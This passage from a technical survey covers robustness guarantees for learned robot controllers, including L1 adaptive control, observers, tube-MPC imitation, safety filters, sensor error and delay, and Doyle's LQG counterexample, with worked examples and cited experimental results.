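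Repeated testing weakens the stated confidence. If each test has a 1% chance of passing a policy it should reject, the chance that at least one such policy passes over 20 rounds of training and testing can be as high as 20%. The engineer can avoid this by freezing the final policy and testing it once more on new scenarios, with the number of runs fixed in advance.

For a tube of radius r, the two kinds of promise are:

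- **Uniform:** for every starting state in the region and every disturbance with ‖d‖ ≤ d̄, the error stays within r at all times.
- **Statistical:** if starting states and disturbances come from the tested distribution, the error exceeds r during a run of the tested length with probability at most ε. The test has a chance of at most δ of accepting a policy for which this is false.

The statistical promise can hold even when the uniform one fails and every disturbance in the test stays within d̄. Suppose the robot with the two-neuron controller has a wall at x = 0.9, and the test draws a new random push between −2 and 2 at every step. In a ten-second run from x = 0, the chance of hitting the wall is below 0.4%, so the statistical promise holds with ε = 1%. A steady push of 2 is within the same limit but drives the robot into the wall in 1.1 seconds. The test almost never produces a steady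 push because it draws each step's push independently.

Real conditions may also differ from every simulated one. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) applied the same training and testing method to very small networks for a quadrotor. Policies that added a learned correction to a linear controller passed the simulated test at all five network sizes, at both 50 and 100 commands per second. Policies that used only a network passed at three sizes at the lower rate and four at the higher. When the team flew the best verified policies of each type on a real quadrotor, the network-only policies completed the route, but those built on the linear controller crashed at both rates. Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, whose model did not match the real drone.

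Curcio and colleagues had proposed using the size of the verified region to measure a policy's quality before deployment. In these flights, the type of policy that crashed had larger verified regions on average.

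## Adding disturbance rejection to a policy already trained

If a policy has no usable certificate, or one whose tube is too wide for the expected wind, an engineer can keep the policy instead of retraining it and add a second controller that estimates and opposes the disturbance, or a filter that blocks commands a robust proof does not allow. Another method trains a network to copy a controller that already has a tube. Each method comes with a proof, but the proof often covers only part of the final system.

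### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control compares the robot's motion with the nominal model's prediction and treats the difference as a disturbance. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adds it to policies trained without disturbances. The robot's true motion is ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u + d, where d also includes the effects of a wrong mass or a weak motor.

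1. Predict the motion. The predicted state x̂ follows the nominal model plus the current disturbance estimate d̂:

   dx̂/dt = f(x) + B(x)u + d̂ − a(x̂ − x).

The last term, with a > 0, pulls the predicted state x̂ back towards the measured state x. Every T seconds, the controller attributes the mismatch between them to a disturbance, which it estimates as d̂ = −a(x̂ − x)/(e^(aT) − 1). It splits this estimate into a matched part B(x)m̂, which the commands can oppose directly, and an unmatched part, which they cannot. It then filters m̂ to remove changes faster than about K radians per second, so that the motors do not respond to sensor noise, and subtracts the filtered m̂ from the policy's command π(x).

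For a constant disturbance, these equations give d̂ = e^(−aT)d from the first update onwards. Cheng and colleagues used a = 10 and T = 0.002 seconds in one simulation, for which the formula gives an estimate of 98% of the true value. On their hardware they mostly used a = 150 and T = 0.005 seconds, for which it gives only 47%.

They prove that, after the first update, the estimation error stays below a bound that goes to zero as T does. The proof assumes that d changes at a limited rate, that the state measurements are exact, and that the state and commands stay within fixed limits. That last assumption is what a tube is supposed to prove, so the result bounds the error of the estimate and not the robot's motion. In an earlier version of the work, *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) leave a guarantee for the whole closed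 loop to future research and expect it to need stronger assumptions, such as fully matched disturbances.

For a simple system, an engineer can calculate the missing tube. The racing drone's loop, ë = −4e − 4ė + d with d̄ = 0.5 m/s², had an exact worst error of 0.125 m. If the estimate is exact, commands change the acceleration instantly, and K = 10, then a steady wind causes no lasting error, and the worst error over winds of any shape falls to 0.018 m, about a seventh of the original.

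The general formula √(m̄/m̲)·d̄/λ would not show this improvement. When the wind suddenly reverses, the filtered estimate still opposes the old wind, so the drone is briefly subject to a disturbance of twice d̄. Putting this remaining disturbance into the formula would give a tube twice as wide as before. The disturbance does little harm because it fades within a fraction of a second, but the formula does not account for this decay. The proof therefore has to include the filter's output as another state variable and analyze the policy, filter and robot as one closed loop.

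### Tests of L1 adaptive control

Cheng and colleagues first trained a policy to swing up and balance a pole on a simulated 0.5 kg cart. With L1 control added, the policy still succeeded when they raised the cart's mass to 3 kg or shortened the pole from 0.6 m to 0.2 m. In ten further tests with random masses and lengths, the combination failed twice, both times after large changes to the pole's mass, which cause unmatched disturbances.

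They then tested a real two-link pendulum with a motor at only one joint. The policy had to swing both links upright under six conditions: the unchanged machine, the motor at half strength, 270 g of added mass, 60% strength with 90 g added, half strength with 450 g added, and a rubber band pulling on the joint between the links. The table shows how many of the six each controller passed.

| Policy | Alone | With L1 control |
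|---|---|---|
| PILCO (learns a model, then plans with it) | 2 | 6 |
| Soft actor-critic (reinforcement learning) | 2 | 5 |
| Soft actor-critic with domain randomisation | 5 | 6 |

With L1 control, the two nominally trained policies did about as well as the randomised one. The L1 controller needed little tuning, although the randomised policy required a slower filter to prevent vibration in the upright position.

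Cheng and colleagues simulated a 4.34 kg quadrotor whose controller came from trajectory optimisation rather than a learned policy. With L1 control, the quadrotor flew close to its ideal path despite weakened propellers or a mass two to five times too large. L1 control worked less well against horizontal wind forces with means between 10 and 25 (presumably newtons, which would give accelerations of 2.3 to 5.8 m/s²). It reduced the error but did not bring the quadrotor close to the ideal path.

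A drone's commands set its total thrust and turning moments. Extra weight is a matched disturbance because thrust opposes it directly. A sideways wind is unmatched because no command directly pushes a level drone sideways. An engineer can make the wind matched by treating acceleration as the command and having a separate, faster controller tilt the drone, but the filter must then be slower than the tilting. In either design, a large estimate of the unmatched disturbance is a sign that the added controller cannot remove the error.

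### The motors need capacity to spare

Cancelling a disturbance uses some of the force that the policy needs for its own corrections. In the earlier example of a robot that tends to fall over, ẋ = x + u + d, the motor is limited to 1 in either direction. The policy u = −3x alone withstands a constant push of up to 2/3 when the robot starts upright. Perfect cancellation raises this limit to just below 1. Under a push of 0.9, however, cancellation leaves the motor only 0.1 for corrections, and the robot falls if its error ever exceeds 0.1.

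The same limit applies to the simulated quadrotor. Hovering at five times the nominal mass takes five times the nominal thrust, but Huang's 27 g drone can produce only 2.25 times its hover thrust.

Commands close to the motor's limit are a warning sign that the motor may deliver less force than commanded. The predictor should receive the command the motor actually delivered. Otherwise its disturbance estimate will include the missing force, the controller will command still more force to compensate, and the estimate will keep growing.

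### A learned prediction with an observer to correct it

An extended state observer also estimates a disturbance from prediction errors, but treats it as an additional state variable. It predicts position, velocity and disturbance together and corrects all three from the measured position. Its bandwidth, ω_o, is how fast it corrects them. If the disturbance changes by at most r per second, a standard observer's estimate lags the true disturbance by at most 3r/ω_o. For the racing drone in a wind whose push changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per second, a bandwidth of 10 leaves at most 0.15 m/s² uncancelled, which causes a position error of at most 0.04 m.

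This lag matters when a disturbance builds up quickly but predictably, as when a landing drone's own airflow bounces off the ground. *Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict the disturbance from the drone's motion and last command, using an ordinary observer's estimates from earlier flights as training data. In flight, the observer estimates only the error in this prediction, and the controller subtracts both the prediction and the estimated error.

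The proof must rule out a feedback loop between the parts. A tracking error changes the network's input and therefore its prediction. The observer takes time to correct that prediction, and meanwhile the wrong estimate adds to the tracking error. The proof requires

λ_e > δ_e + c_o and λ_o > ε_o + c_e,

where λ_e and λ_o measure how strongly the tracking error and the observer's error die out. The terms c_o and c_e measure how strongly each error feeds the other, and δ_e and ε_o are losses from the bounding steps. The coupling c_o grows with the square of L_N, the most that the network's output can change per unit change of its input. Zhang and colleagues limit L_N by rescaling the network's weights during training.

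That limit alone is not enough, because c_e does not depend on L_N. Their theorem omits the two inequalities, although its proof uses them, and the paper gives no numerical values for checking them on their drone. The proof also assumes limits on how fast the disturbance and the command can change. They enforce the limit on the command in software. The limit on the disturbance is harder to justify, since the disturbance depends on the drone's velocity and can change slowly only if the drone's motion is already bounded.

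The table gives the height errors, in centimetres, from flights of a real drone. The first two columns are averages over five landings, and the last is the root-mean-square error over five cycles of fast flight near the ground. "PD" is a standard controller that reacts to errors in position and velocity.

| Controller | Flat ground | Beside a slope | Fast flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 10.95 | not reported | 4.08 |
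| PD with network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| PD with observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| PD with both | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |
| PD with both, network retrained | not reported | not reported | 0.89 |

The combination of network and observer performed best where the network had trained. On unfamiliar terrain, the observer alone did better because it no longer had to correct the network's errors. After retraining on 30 seconds of fast flight, the combination again outperformed the observer alone. Five landings are a small sample, and the observer's results on flat ground had a standard deviation as large as their average.

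Lowering L_N from 1 to 0.5 made the combination less dependent on familiar conditions. The error rose from 0.37 to 0.71 cm on flat ground but fell from 1.53 to 0.63 cm beside the slope. In flight, a growing correction from the observer shows that the network's predictions have become unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues' proof applies to the PD controller. To replace that controller with a trained policy, an engineer must first show that the policy's closed loop keeps the error bounded when part of the disturbance remains. The engineer can show this with a contraction metric.

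### Copying a controller that has a tube

A tube-based predictive controller plans a path x̄ with commands ū for the undisturbed model, and keeps the plan far enough from obstacles and motor limits to leave room for the tube. It then issues

u = ū + K(x − x̄),

where the matrix K pulls the robot back towards the plan. For a linear model, engineers can compute a set Z of deviations with the property that, from any deviation in Z, every permitted disturbance leaves the next deviation in Z too. This set is the cross-section of the tube.

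However, the planning is slow. It took 8.4 milliseconds per command on a drone's onboard computer, while a network trained to imitate the controller took 0.03 milliseconds. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation* (Tagliabue and How, 2023) trains such a network from a single simulated flight without disturbances.

A network trained to copy only a calm flight gets examples only of states near the plan, so it doesn't learn how to return after a gust. Tagliabue and How add states from the tube. At each of the 70 time steps, they enclose the tube in an eight-dimensional box, take the centre of each of its 16 faces, and compute the correct command there with the formula above. This gives 1,120 extra examples from the one flight without simulating a push. The disturbance bound affects these examples only through the size of the tube, which they designed for forces of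 up to 35% of the drone's weight, equivalent to an acceleration of 3.4 m/s².

In simulated tests with forces of 25 to 30% of the robot's weight, the resulting networks stayed within their limits in at least 99.9% of flights. Without the extra states, networks that only copied the controller's calm flights never succeeded. Networks that also flew during training, while the controller supplied the right command for each state they reached, succeeded in 97.6% of flights but needed 20 to 30 demonstrations. Imitation with random disturbances in the demonstrations succeeded in about 99% of flights and first averaged 100% after 15 to 20 demonstrations.

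Tagliabue and How then used the network to fly a real drone in a circle at 3.5 m/s, in winds of up to 10 m/s. The table gives average distances in metres, horizontal then vertical.

| Condition | Tube-based controller, from the path | Network, from the tube-based controller's flight |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.27, 0.16 | 0.04, 0.03 |
| Hanging load of 250 g | 0.31, 0.56 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| Hanging load and wind | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.04, 0.04 |
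| Drag plate and wind | 0.34, 0.29 | 0.06, 0.03 |

An ordinary predictive controller stayed closer to the path horizontally than the tube-based controller and the network did, but it broke a position limit under the load and wind, while the other two broke none.

In these flights, the network imitated the original controller closely on average, but the tube is proved only for the original controller. If the network's command differs from the original by ε(x), the robot moves as if an extra disturbance B(x)ε(x) acted on it. In the racing drone's loop, an imitation error of up to 0.1 m/s² on top of a wind disturbance of 0.5 m/s² widens the exact tube from 0.125 m to 0.15 m.

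The bound on ε has to hold throughout the wider tube, so the engineer first designs the tube for 0.6 m/s², then trains the network on states from that tube, and finally uses a verification program to check that the commands differ by at most 0.1 everywhere in it. If they do, the tube of 0.15 m also holds for the network. The training examples do not reach the corners of the eight-dimensional box, which are 2.8 times as far from its centre as the face centres are. Tagliabue and How also tried training on all 256 corners, which took 114 seconds instead of 3.8.

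*Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the conference paper that introduced the method, already includes imitation error among the disturbances the tube must cover. Neither that paper nor Tagliabue and How's proves a bound on this error, and Tagliabue and How leave certifying the network to future work. They also estimate the tube's size from random simulations, which can miss the worst disturbance.

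The method also depends on the controller that carries out the commands. A second network, trained for about 100 seconds on two demonstrations, made a real drone perform a full flip five times in a row. Before repeating the flip with a hanging load or a drag plate, Tagliabue and How had to strengthen the separate controller that turns the drone, because its design did not account for either.

If a drone leaves the tube while the disturbance is within its bound, imitation error is one possible cause. The engineer can check by running the original controller on the recorded states and comparing its commands with the network's.

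### Changing a command only when the proof requires it

A projection layer leaves the policy's command unchanged if it satisfies a robust stability condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) introduced this method for neural-network policies in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*. They first compute a linear controller and a Lyapunov function V that are valid under every permitted disturbance. At each state, a command satisfies the condition if it makes V fall at a chosen rate even under the worst of these disturbances.

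For the robot that tends to fall over, let the disturbance be at most 0.5|x|, take V = x², and require dV/dt ≤ −V. In the worst case, dV/dt = 3x² + 2xu, so when x is positive, the layer permits only commands u ≤ −2x. At x = 0.3, it changes a command of −0.4 to −0.6 but leaves −0.9 unchanged. The guarantee holds for any network, trained or not, because the layer enforces the condition at every state. Donti and colleagues train the network with the layer in place so that it learns to work with the corrections.

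On a simulated planar quadrotor, where lower scores mean better control, an ordinary reinforcement learning policy scored 7.7 under normal conditions and 137.6 under disturbances chosen to do the most harm. With the projection layer, the scores were 8.3 and 26.5. The robust linear controller scored 13.8 and 64.8. Stability did not always mean good performance, since on a small electricity grid under the worst disturbances, the policy with the projection layer scored 8.91 and the linear controller scored 0.99.

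In the main setting, the disturbance bound shrinks to zero as the state and command do. This suits modelling errors but not a steady gust, which still pushes when the robot is on target. For a gust of up to d̄, the same condition would require a command of at most −d̄ just to one side of the target and at least d̄ just to the other. The engineer can instead enforce the condition only beyond a chosen distance r from the target, which proves that the robot settles within that distance.

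The permitted set also does not account for motor limits. In the example, a motor limited to 1 cannot deliver any permitted command once |x| exceeds 0.5. A program that reports when this happens clearly signals that the guarantee no longer holds.

A safety filter works similarly but protects a set of safe states. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network V that is zero or negative only at safe states. A verification program then proves that a simple backup controller never leaves the set where V ≤ 0. During operation, the filter predicts the next state under the policy's command. If that state is in the set, the filter allows the command; otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

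This guarantee does not cover disturbances, because it assumes that the model is exact. The filter accepts a command even if the predicted state lies on the edge of the set, where any outward push would take the robot outside it.

Clement and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated model car with random obstacles, a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and errors in the perceived free space and heading. The car's ordinary controller collided in all five runs, the backup controller alone in four, and the filtered controller in none. Five runs without a collision are compatible, at the 95% level, with a collision rate of up to 45%. The backup controller is proven not to collide if it starts in the verified set and the model is exact, so either some runs began outside the set or the simulated car did not match the model. The filtered car could also brake when its predicted state left the set,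 which the proof does not cover. The filter intervened 58% of the time on average, a rate high enough to justify checking the policy or the model.

Clement and colleagues suggest a safety margin for errors in the backup controller's model. Both the filter's test and the backup controller need a margin for wind. If a disturbance can shift the next state by at most δ, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the filter should accept a command only if the predicted V is at most −Lδ. The verification program must also prove that the backup controller's command meets this condition from every state in the set.

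The two-neuron controller from the verification example can serve as such a backup in the region |x| ≤ 1 for pushes of up to 2, which shift the next state by at most 0.2. The filter may then accept another policy's command only if the predicted state is within 0.8 of the target.

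## What the robot must sense

Most of the proofs so far assume that the policy knows the true state x. An engineer can account for wrong sensor readings and short delays by enlarging the disturbance bound. Missing readings are a harder problem, and some rule out a certificate.

### Sensor error as a disturbance

Suppose the policy acts on x + v instead of x, where the sensor error v never exceeds v̄ in size. The motion is then

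ẋ = f(x) + B(x)π(x + v) + d = f_cl(x) + d + B(x)[π(x + v) − π(x)].

The last term is the effect of the wrong command, and it pushes on the robot just as wind does. Let L be the most that the command can change per unit change in the policy's input, and let ‖B‖ be the largest factor by which B(x) can multiply a command's magnitude anywhere in the region. The term is then at most ‖B‖·L·v̄. The engineer adds this bound to d̄, and the final error is at most √(m̄/m̲)·(d̄ + ‖B‖Lv̄)/λ.

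Stronger feedback raises both λ and L. For example, if ẋ = u + d and u = −k(x + v), then λ and L both equal k, and the final error is at most d̄/k + v̄. With d̄ = 0.5 and v̄ = 0.05, this bound is 0.30 at k = 2 and 0.10 at k = 10. No gain can bring the bound below 0.05, because a constant sensor error of 0.05 makes the robot settle 0.05 away from its target. At k = 10, the sensor error alone can change the command by 0.5, the same amount needed to oppose the strongest wind.

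If the readings arrive τ seconds late, the undisturbed closed loop becomes ẋ(t) = −kx(t − τ), which is stable only if kτ is below π/2. At exactly π/2, x = cos(kt) solves the equation, so the robot oscillates forever. At k = 10, the delay must be under 0.157 s.

A delay can worsen control well before it makes the loop unstable. The table gives the worst final error over winds and sensor errors of any shape within the same bounds.

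| Gain k | No delay | Delay of 0.1 s | Delay at which stability ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.785 s |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.314 s |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.157 s |

At k = 2 the delay makes no difference. As long as kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, a brief push leaves an error that never changes sign, so a steady push is the worst case. At k = 10 the robot overshoots, and gusts that change direction at the right moments nearly triple the error. Of these three gains, 5 works best for the delayed robot, but 10 would look best in a simulator without delay.

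An engineer can rarely compute the exact effect of a delay on a learned policy, but can treat the delay as sensor error. A reading that is τ seconds old differs from the present state by at most τ times the robot's top speed. In the example, the top speed depends on the error, so the undelayed bound is multiplied by (1 + kτ)/(1 − kτ). At k = 5 this gives 0.45, which is valid but almost three times the true value. Once kτ reaches 1, this method gives no bound. Engineers can also measure the tolerance directly. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes experiments that estimate, without a model, how much extra delay or motor strength a controller tolerates.

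### When no reading depends on position

No certificate can prove that a robot's position errors shrink if neither the policy's input nor the equations of motion depend on its position. This condition holds for a drone in open air that measures its tilt and velocity but not its position, and for a legged robot on a level floor that senses only its joints. If two identical copies of such a robot start one metre apart, they get the same readings, issue the same commands and move in the same way, so they stay one metre apart.

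The contraction inequality leads to the same conclusion. Let e be the direction of the shift. The closed-loop dynamics do not change along e, so Ae = 0, and the inequality reduces to eᵀṀe ≤ −2λeᵀMe. The weight that M gives to position must therefore keep falling along the motion at a rate of at least 2λ. But it can only fall from m̄ to m̲, which takes at most ln(m̄/m̲)/(2λ) seconds. With m̄/m̲ = 100 and λ = 0.5, the inequality must fail somewhere on every motion that lasts longer than 4.6 seconds. If a verification program reports that the inequality holds everywhere, either the engineer has set up the check wrongly or the policy receives the position after all.

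Suppose a drone's velocity w obeys ẇ = −2w + d, where d is the disturbance from wind. A steady disturbance of 0.5 m/s² holds the velocity at 0.25 m/s, which carries the drone 15 metres off course every minute. The engineer can still leave position out of the state and certify the velocity, whose error is at most d̄/2, where d̄ is the bound on the size of d. This also bounds the drift over a flight of known length.

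A robot that senses only its velocity can't correct position errors, even with memory. Its policy can add up the measured velocity to track position, but the memory then becomes part of the state. If an engineer shifted the robot without changing its memory, the robot would never correct the shift. A velocity sensor that reads 1 cm/s too high causes a position error of 36 metres in an hour. To correct such errors, the robot needs either a sensor whose readings depend on position, such as a camera or satellite navigation, or surroundings that push it back, such as a bowl-shaped floor.

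### Estimating hidden variables

Other hidden variables do affect the readings, so a robot can work them out over time. For example, it can calculate a pendulum's speed from successive readings of its angle. An estimator, or observer, works out these variables by using each new reading to correct a model's prediction of the state. The controller then acts on the estimated state x̂.

The classical warning about this arrangement comes from linear optimal control, in which the controller minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. When such a controller measures the full state, it remains stable as long as the motor has at least half the modelled effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no tolerance is guaranteed when an optimal estimator supplies the state instead.

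Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, and errors in both grow if nothing corrects them. The motor acts on the second variable and the sensor measures the first. Let q be the weight on errors relative to commands, and σ the strength of the random forces relative to sensor noise. The optimal feedback and estimator gains are proportional to

a = 2 + √(4 + q) and b = 2 + √(4 + σ).

If the real motor is μ times as strong as modelled, the loop can be stable only if μ < 1 + 1/(ab). Since a and b are never below 4, a motor 6.25% stronger than modelled destabilises the loop whatever the weights. With q = σ = 1,000, a motor 0.09% stronger is enough to destabilise it.

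The estimator uses the modelled motor strength to predict the effect of each command. If the real motor is stronger, the prediction is wrong by an amount proportional to the command, and the controller reacts to that error with further commands. This effect does not appear in simulations that use the exact model. With q = σ = 1, the errors decay at a rate of at least 0.6 per second.

For the same weights, a note on the problem, *doyle counterexample*, compares several controllers.

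| Controller | Stable range of motor strength | Tolerated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, full state | 0.47 upwards | 0.270 s |
| Optimal, with estimator | 0.92 to 1.06 | 0.132 s |
| PID (a standard hand-tuned controller) | 0.33 upwards | 0.077 s |

The PID controller tolerates a far wider range of motor strengths than the optimal controller with an estimator, but it tolerates less delay, so an engineer has to check both tolerances. The note also shows that the estimator can recover almost the full-state margins if the designer makes a different assumption about the noise.

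### The same weakness in reinforcement learning

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used a discrete-time version of Doyle's example as a training task. The reward was the negative of the optimal-control cost. The policy received only the sensor readings and had two memory variables and four adjustable parameters. They started from 30,000 random parameter settings and improved each one with 100 gradient steps, computing the gradients exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs.

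The best policy's cost was only 8.3% above the optimum, but the policy became unstable if the motor was 1.1% stronger or 3.7% weaker than in training. The optimal controller was even more fragile, becoming unstable if the motor was 0.07% stronger or 2% weaker.

Their second example was a simplified flexible aircraft. In 25 training runs, the costs lay between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the optimum of 0.0072. But the change in motor strength that the policies were guaranteed to tolerate ranged from 1.3% to 31%. An engineer who compared only the costs would hardly have noticed this difference in tolerance.

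In Doyle's example, stronger random forces in training reduce the tolerance, because they make the estimator give less weight to its own predictions and react more sharply to each reading. A higher penalty on errors reduces it too. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the command by a random factor during training, drawn from a range of up to 40% either side of 1. Widening the range increased the tolerance but worsened control performance.

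This is direct evidence against relying on nominal training for a robot that senses only part of its state. The unperturbed runs were not strictly nominal, since they included random forces. But Doyle's formula also covers the case without random forces (σ = 0), and with q = 1,000 the controller still tolerates less than 0.75% excess motor strength. Both examples are small linear systems, so the figures are weak evidence about large networks. They do show that a policy can earn a nearly optimal reward in an accurate simulator and fail on a robot whose motor is 1% stronger.

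### Certificates that include the estimator

To avoid this problem, the proof has to treat the robot, estimator and controller as one closed loop whose state consists of x and the estimation error x̂ − x.

In simple cases the engineer can bound the two errors one after the other. For the robot ẋ = u + d with readings y = x + v, let the estimator be

dx̂/dt = u + ℓ(y − x̂), and let u = −kx̂.

The estimation error settles to at most d̄/ℓ + v̄. The first term arises because the estimator does not account for the wind and so lags behind its effect. Using this total as the sensor error gives a final error of at most d̄/k + d̄/ℓ + v̄. With k = ℓ = 10, d̄ = 0.5 and v̄ = 0.05, this bound is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for a controller that uses the raw readings. The estimator smooths out rapid noise, but the worst case includes constant sensor errors, which it cannot remove.

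In *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning*, Tagliabue and How (2022) use this kind of calculation to extend their tube imitation method to robots without full state information. Their tube covers the estimation error and the distance between the estimate and the plan. To train a drone policy that takes camera images, they use a 3D model of the surroundings to render views from states throughout the tube. In simulation with noise and disturbances, the policy followed its path in more than 90% of flights after a single demonstration.

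The tube depends on a linear model and on bounds for the disturbance and sensor error. Tagliabue and How also assume that a single noisy measurement contains the whole state, and that the network responds to noise much as the original estimator does. The second assumption is the more important one to check, because a network that is more sensitive to its images has a larger L and needs a wider tube.

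In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train a controller, an estimator and a Lyapunov function together for nonlinear robots. They use gradient search to find states where the Lyapunov function fails to decrease, and train the networks on these counterexamples. Training easily diverged unless the loss also penalised the estimator's prediction errors. After training, they use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check that the function decreases over a whole region of true states and estimation errors.

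Researchers have verified a pendulum controller that receives only the angle, with a motor limited to a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. They have also verified a controller for a planar quadrotor that measures distances to the ground along six laser beams. Because the ground is level, these distances don't reveal horizontal position, and the quadrotor's task is only to hold a fixed height.

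| System | Full state | Partial readings |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 33 s | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.1 hours | 8.9 hours |

The table shows how long verification took. The estimation errors double the number of variables, to eight for the quadrotor with laser beams, and the estimator adds another network to the function that the program must bound. Yang and colleagues name the number of dimensions as the method's main limit. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the same combined state, so its number of variables also doubles.

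Their proof covers errors in the initial state but no wind or sensor noise. An engineer can add both by extending the robust check of Li and colleagues with the sensor error as another input. For the two-neuron controller with a step of 0.1 seconds, the next state becomes

x⁺ = 0.8x − 0.3v + 0.1d.

A robot in the region |x| ≤ 1 stays there if 0.3v̄ + 0.1d̄ ≤ 0.2, where v̄ is the largest sensor error and d̄ is the largest push. A sensor error of 0.2 lowers the largest permitted push from 2 to 1.4, and an error of more than two-thirds leaves no guarantee even with no push.

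Another approach is to certify the estimator separately. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) learns a model, an estimator and a certificate from data. The certificate bounds the estimation error in terms of the disturbance, and any controller whose proof allows for an error of that size can use the estimator. As with other learned models, the model's errors count as part of the disturbance. Computation is an obstacle here too. According to *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026), the matrix inequalities that such proofs usually require are a bottleneck for neural networks.

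A learned estimator may predict its readings accurately and still fail to contract. *Geometry Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning Enabled Observers* (2026) explains that the estimation error depends on the slope of the learned sensor model, not just on its accuracy. Suppose the true reading is x and the network learns x + 0.01 sin(200x). Its error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 2cos(200x), and where that is negative, the correction pushes two nearby estimates apart. In this example, the engineer can still treat the ripple as a sensor error of 0.01, but a proof that requires contraction everywhere fails.

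The method in that paper checks contraction while the robot runs. If the usual correction gain fails the check, the program switches to the nearest gain it can certify. If it finds none, it keeps the usual gain and reports that no certificate is available. A guarantee over many steps requires the check to succeed at every step.

### Keeping away from limits with uncertain readings

A robot sometimes has to respect a limit rather than follow a path. A barrier function is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the barrier condition limits how fast the function may fall as the robot approaches the edge. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin for sensor error to this condition.

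Consider a robot with ẋ = u and a wall at x = 1. The barrier function is 1 − x, and if it may fall at a rate of at most α(1 − x), the permitted commands are u ≤ α(1 − x). When the measured position x̂ may be wrong by up to ε, the robust version is

u ≤ α(1 − x̂ − ε).

The robot slows to a stop by the time it measures a distance of ε to the wall, so it cannot hit the wall even if the measurement is off by as much as ε. If the effect of a command depends on the state, this safety margin also grows with the size of the command, because a large command in the wrong place can do more harm.

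Dean and colleagues rearrange the condition to find how much error the system can tolerate at each state. The tolerance is large where commands strongly affect safety, or where the robot would stay safe without them. The designer should collect more training images for the perception system at states where the tolerance is small.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch within limits. With a constant pitch error of 0.2, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set and the robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same in a second test, where a program trained on 800 images estimated position and pitch from a camera. But the largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the proof did not strictly cover that run.

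The proof also requires constants that bound how fast the terms of the barrier condition change. Dean and colleagues estimated these constants from slopes between neighbouring grid points, so the estimates are not guaranteed bounds. They also assumed that one measurement determines the whole state, so the result does not apply directly to a robot that needs an estimator.

### Privileged information in training

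A simulator provides the full state, including variables the real robot cannot measure. Engineers call these variables privileged information and use them during training.

Asymmetric actor-critic methods give extra information to the critic, a network that predicts future reward and is needed only during training. The policy still receives only sensor readings. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy's gradient. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) analyses how quickly such training converges when the critic is linear. These results concern how well the policy learns and do not show that the resulting closed loop is stable.

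In distillation, a teacher policy learns with the full state, and a student policy then learns to imitate it from sensor readings. Because the teacher already has the full state, it never has to look around, so the student doesn't learn to either. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that distillation can fail and gives a condition under which it works.

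*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated walking robots that see only their last three camera images. In its theoretical model, distillation competes with direct reinforcement learning if the motion is deterministic, but random motion can leave an error that no amount of training removes. In its experiments, distillation also became less competitive as motor noise increased, though training the teacher with additional motor noise sometimes made it easier to imitate. A calm simulator therefore favours distillation, and a student that does well there may do worse in wind.

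Song and colleagues also bound the loss in reward. If the student has a small chance of estimating the state incorrectly at each step, its total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by at most about twice the sum of those chances. With a 0.1% chance at each of 100 steps, the loss is at most about 0.2. This bound applies to the average reward across runs, so a single run can lose more.

The certificate can also use privileged information. Zinage and colleagues give their metric the position and velocity from the simulator, while the policy receives only the joint configuration. This is legitimate because a metric describes the true motion and does not have to run on the robot. But the policy gains no new information, so the matrix A must still contain the derivative of π(h(x)), computed with the real robot's sensors, and the symmetry argument applies whatever information the metric receives.

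A teacher's certificate does not automatically apply to its student. If two hidden states produce the same history of readings, and the teacher commands +1 in the first and −1 in the second, the student's command will differ from the teacher's by at least 1 in one of them. An engineer who wants to use the teacher's certificate has to count this difference as imitation error.

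## One certificate checked in full: a four-legged robot in a wind tunnel

Zinage and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to balance in a handstand, tested it in a wind tunnel, and published a proof meant to explain why it would stay up. Their method, ContractionPPO, combines most of the ideas described so far: a policy trained without strong wind, a learned metric, sensors that measure only part of the state, and an error bound containing d̄. The robot kept its balance at every wind speed they report. But the proof's main theorem has a sign error, and no robot can pass the test it gives once the sign is corrected.

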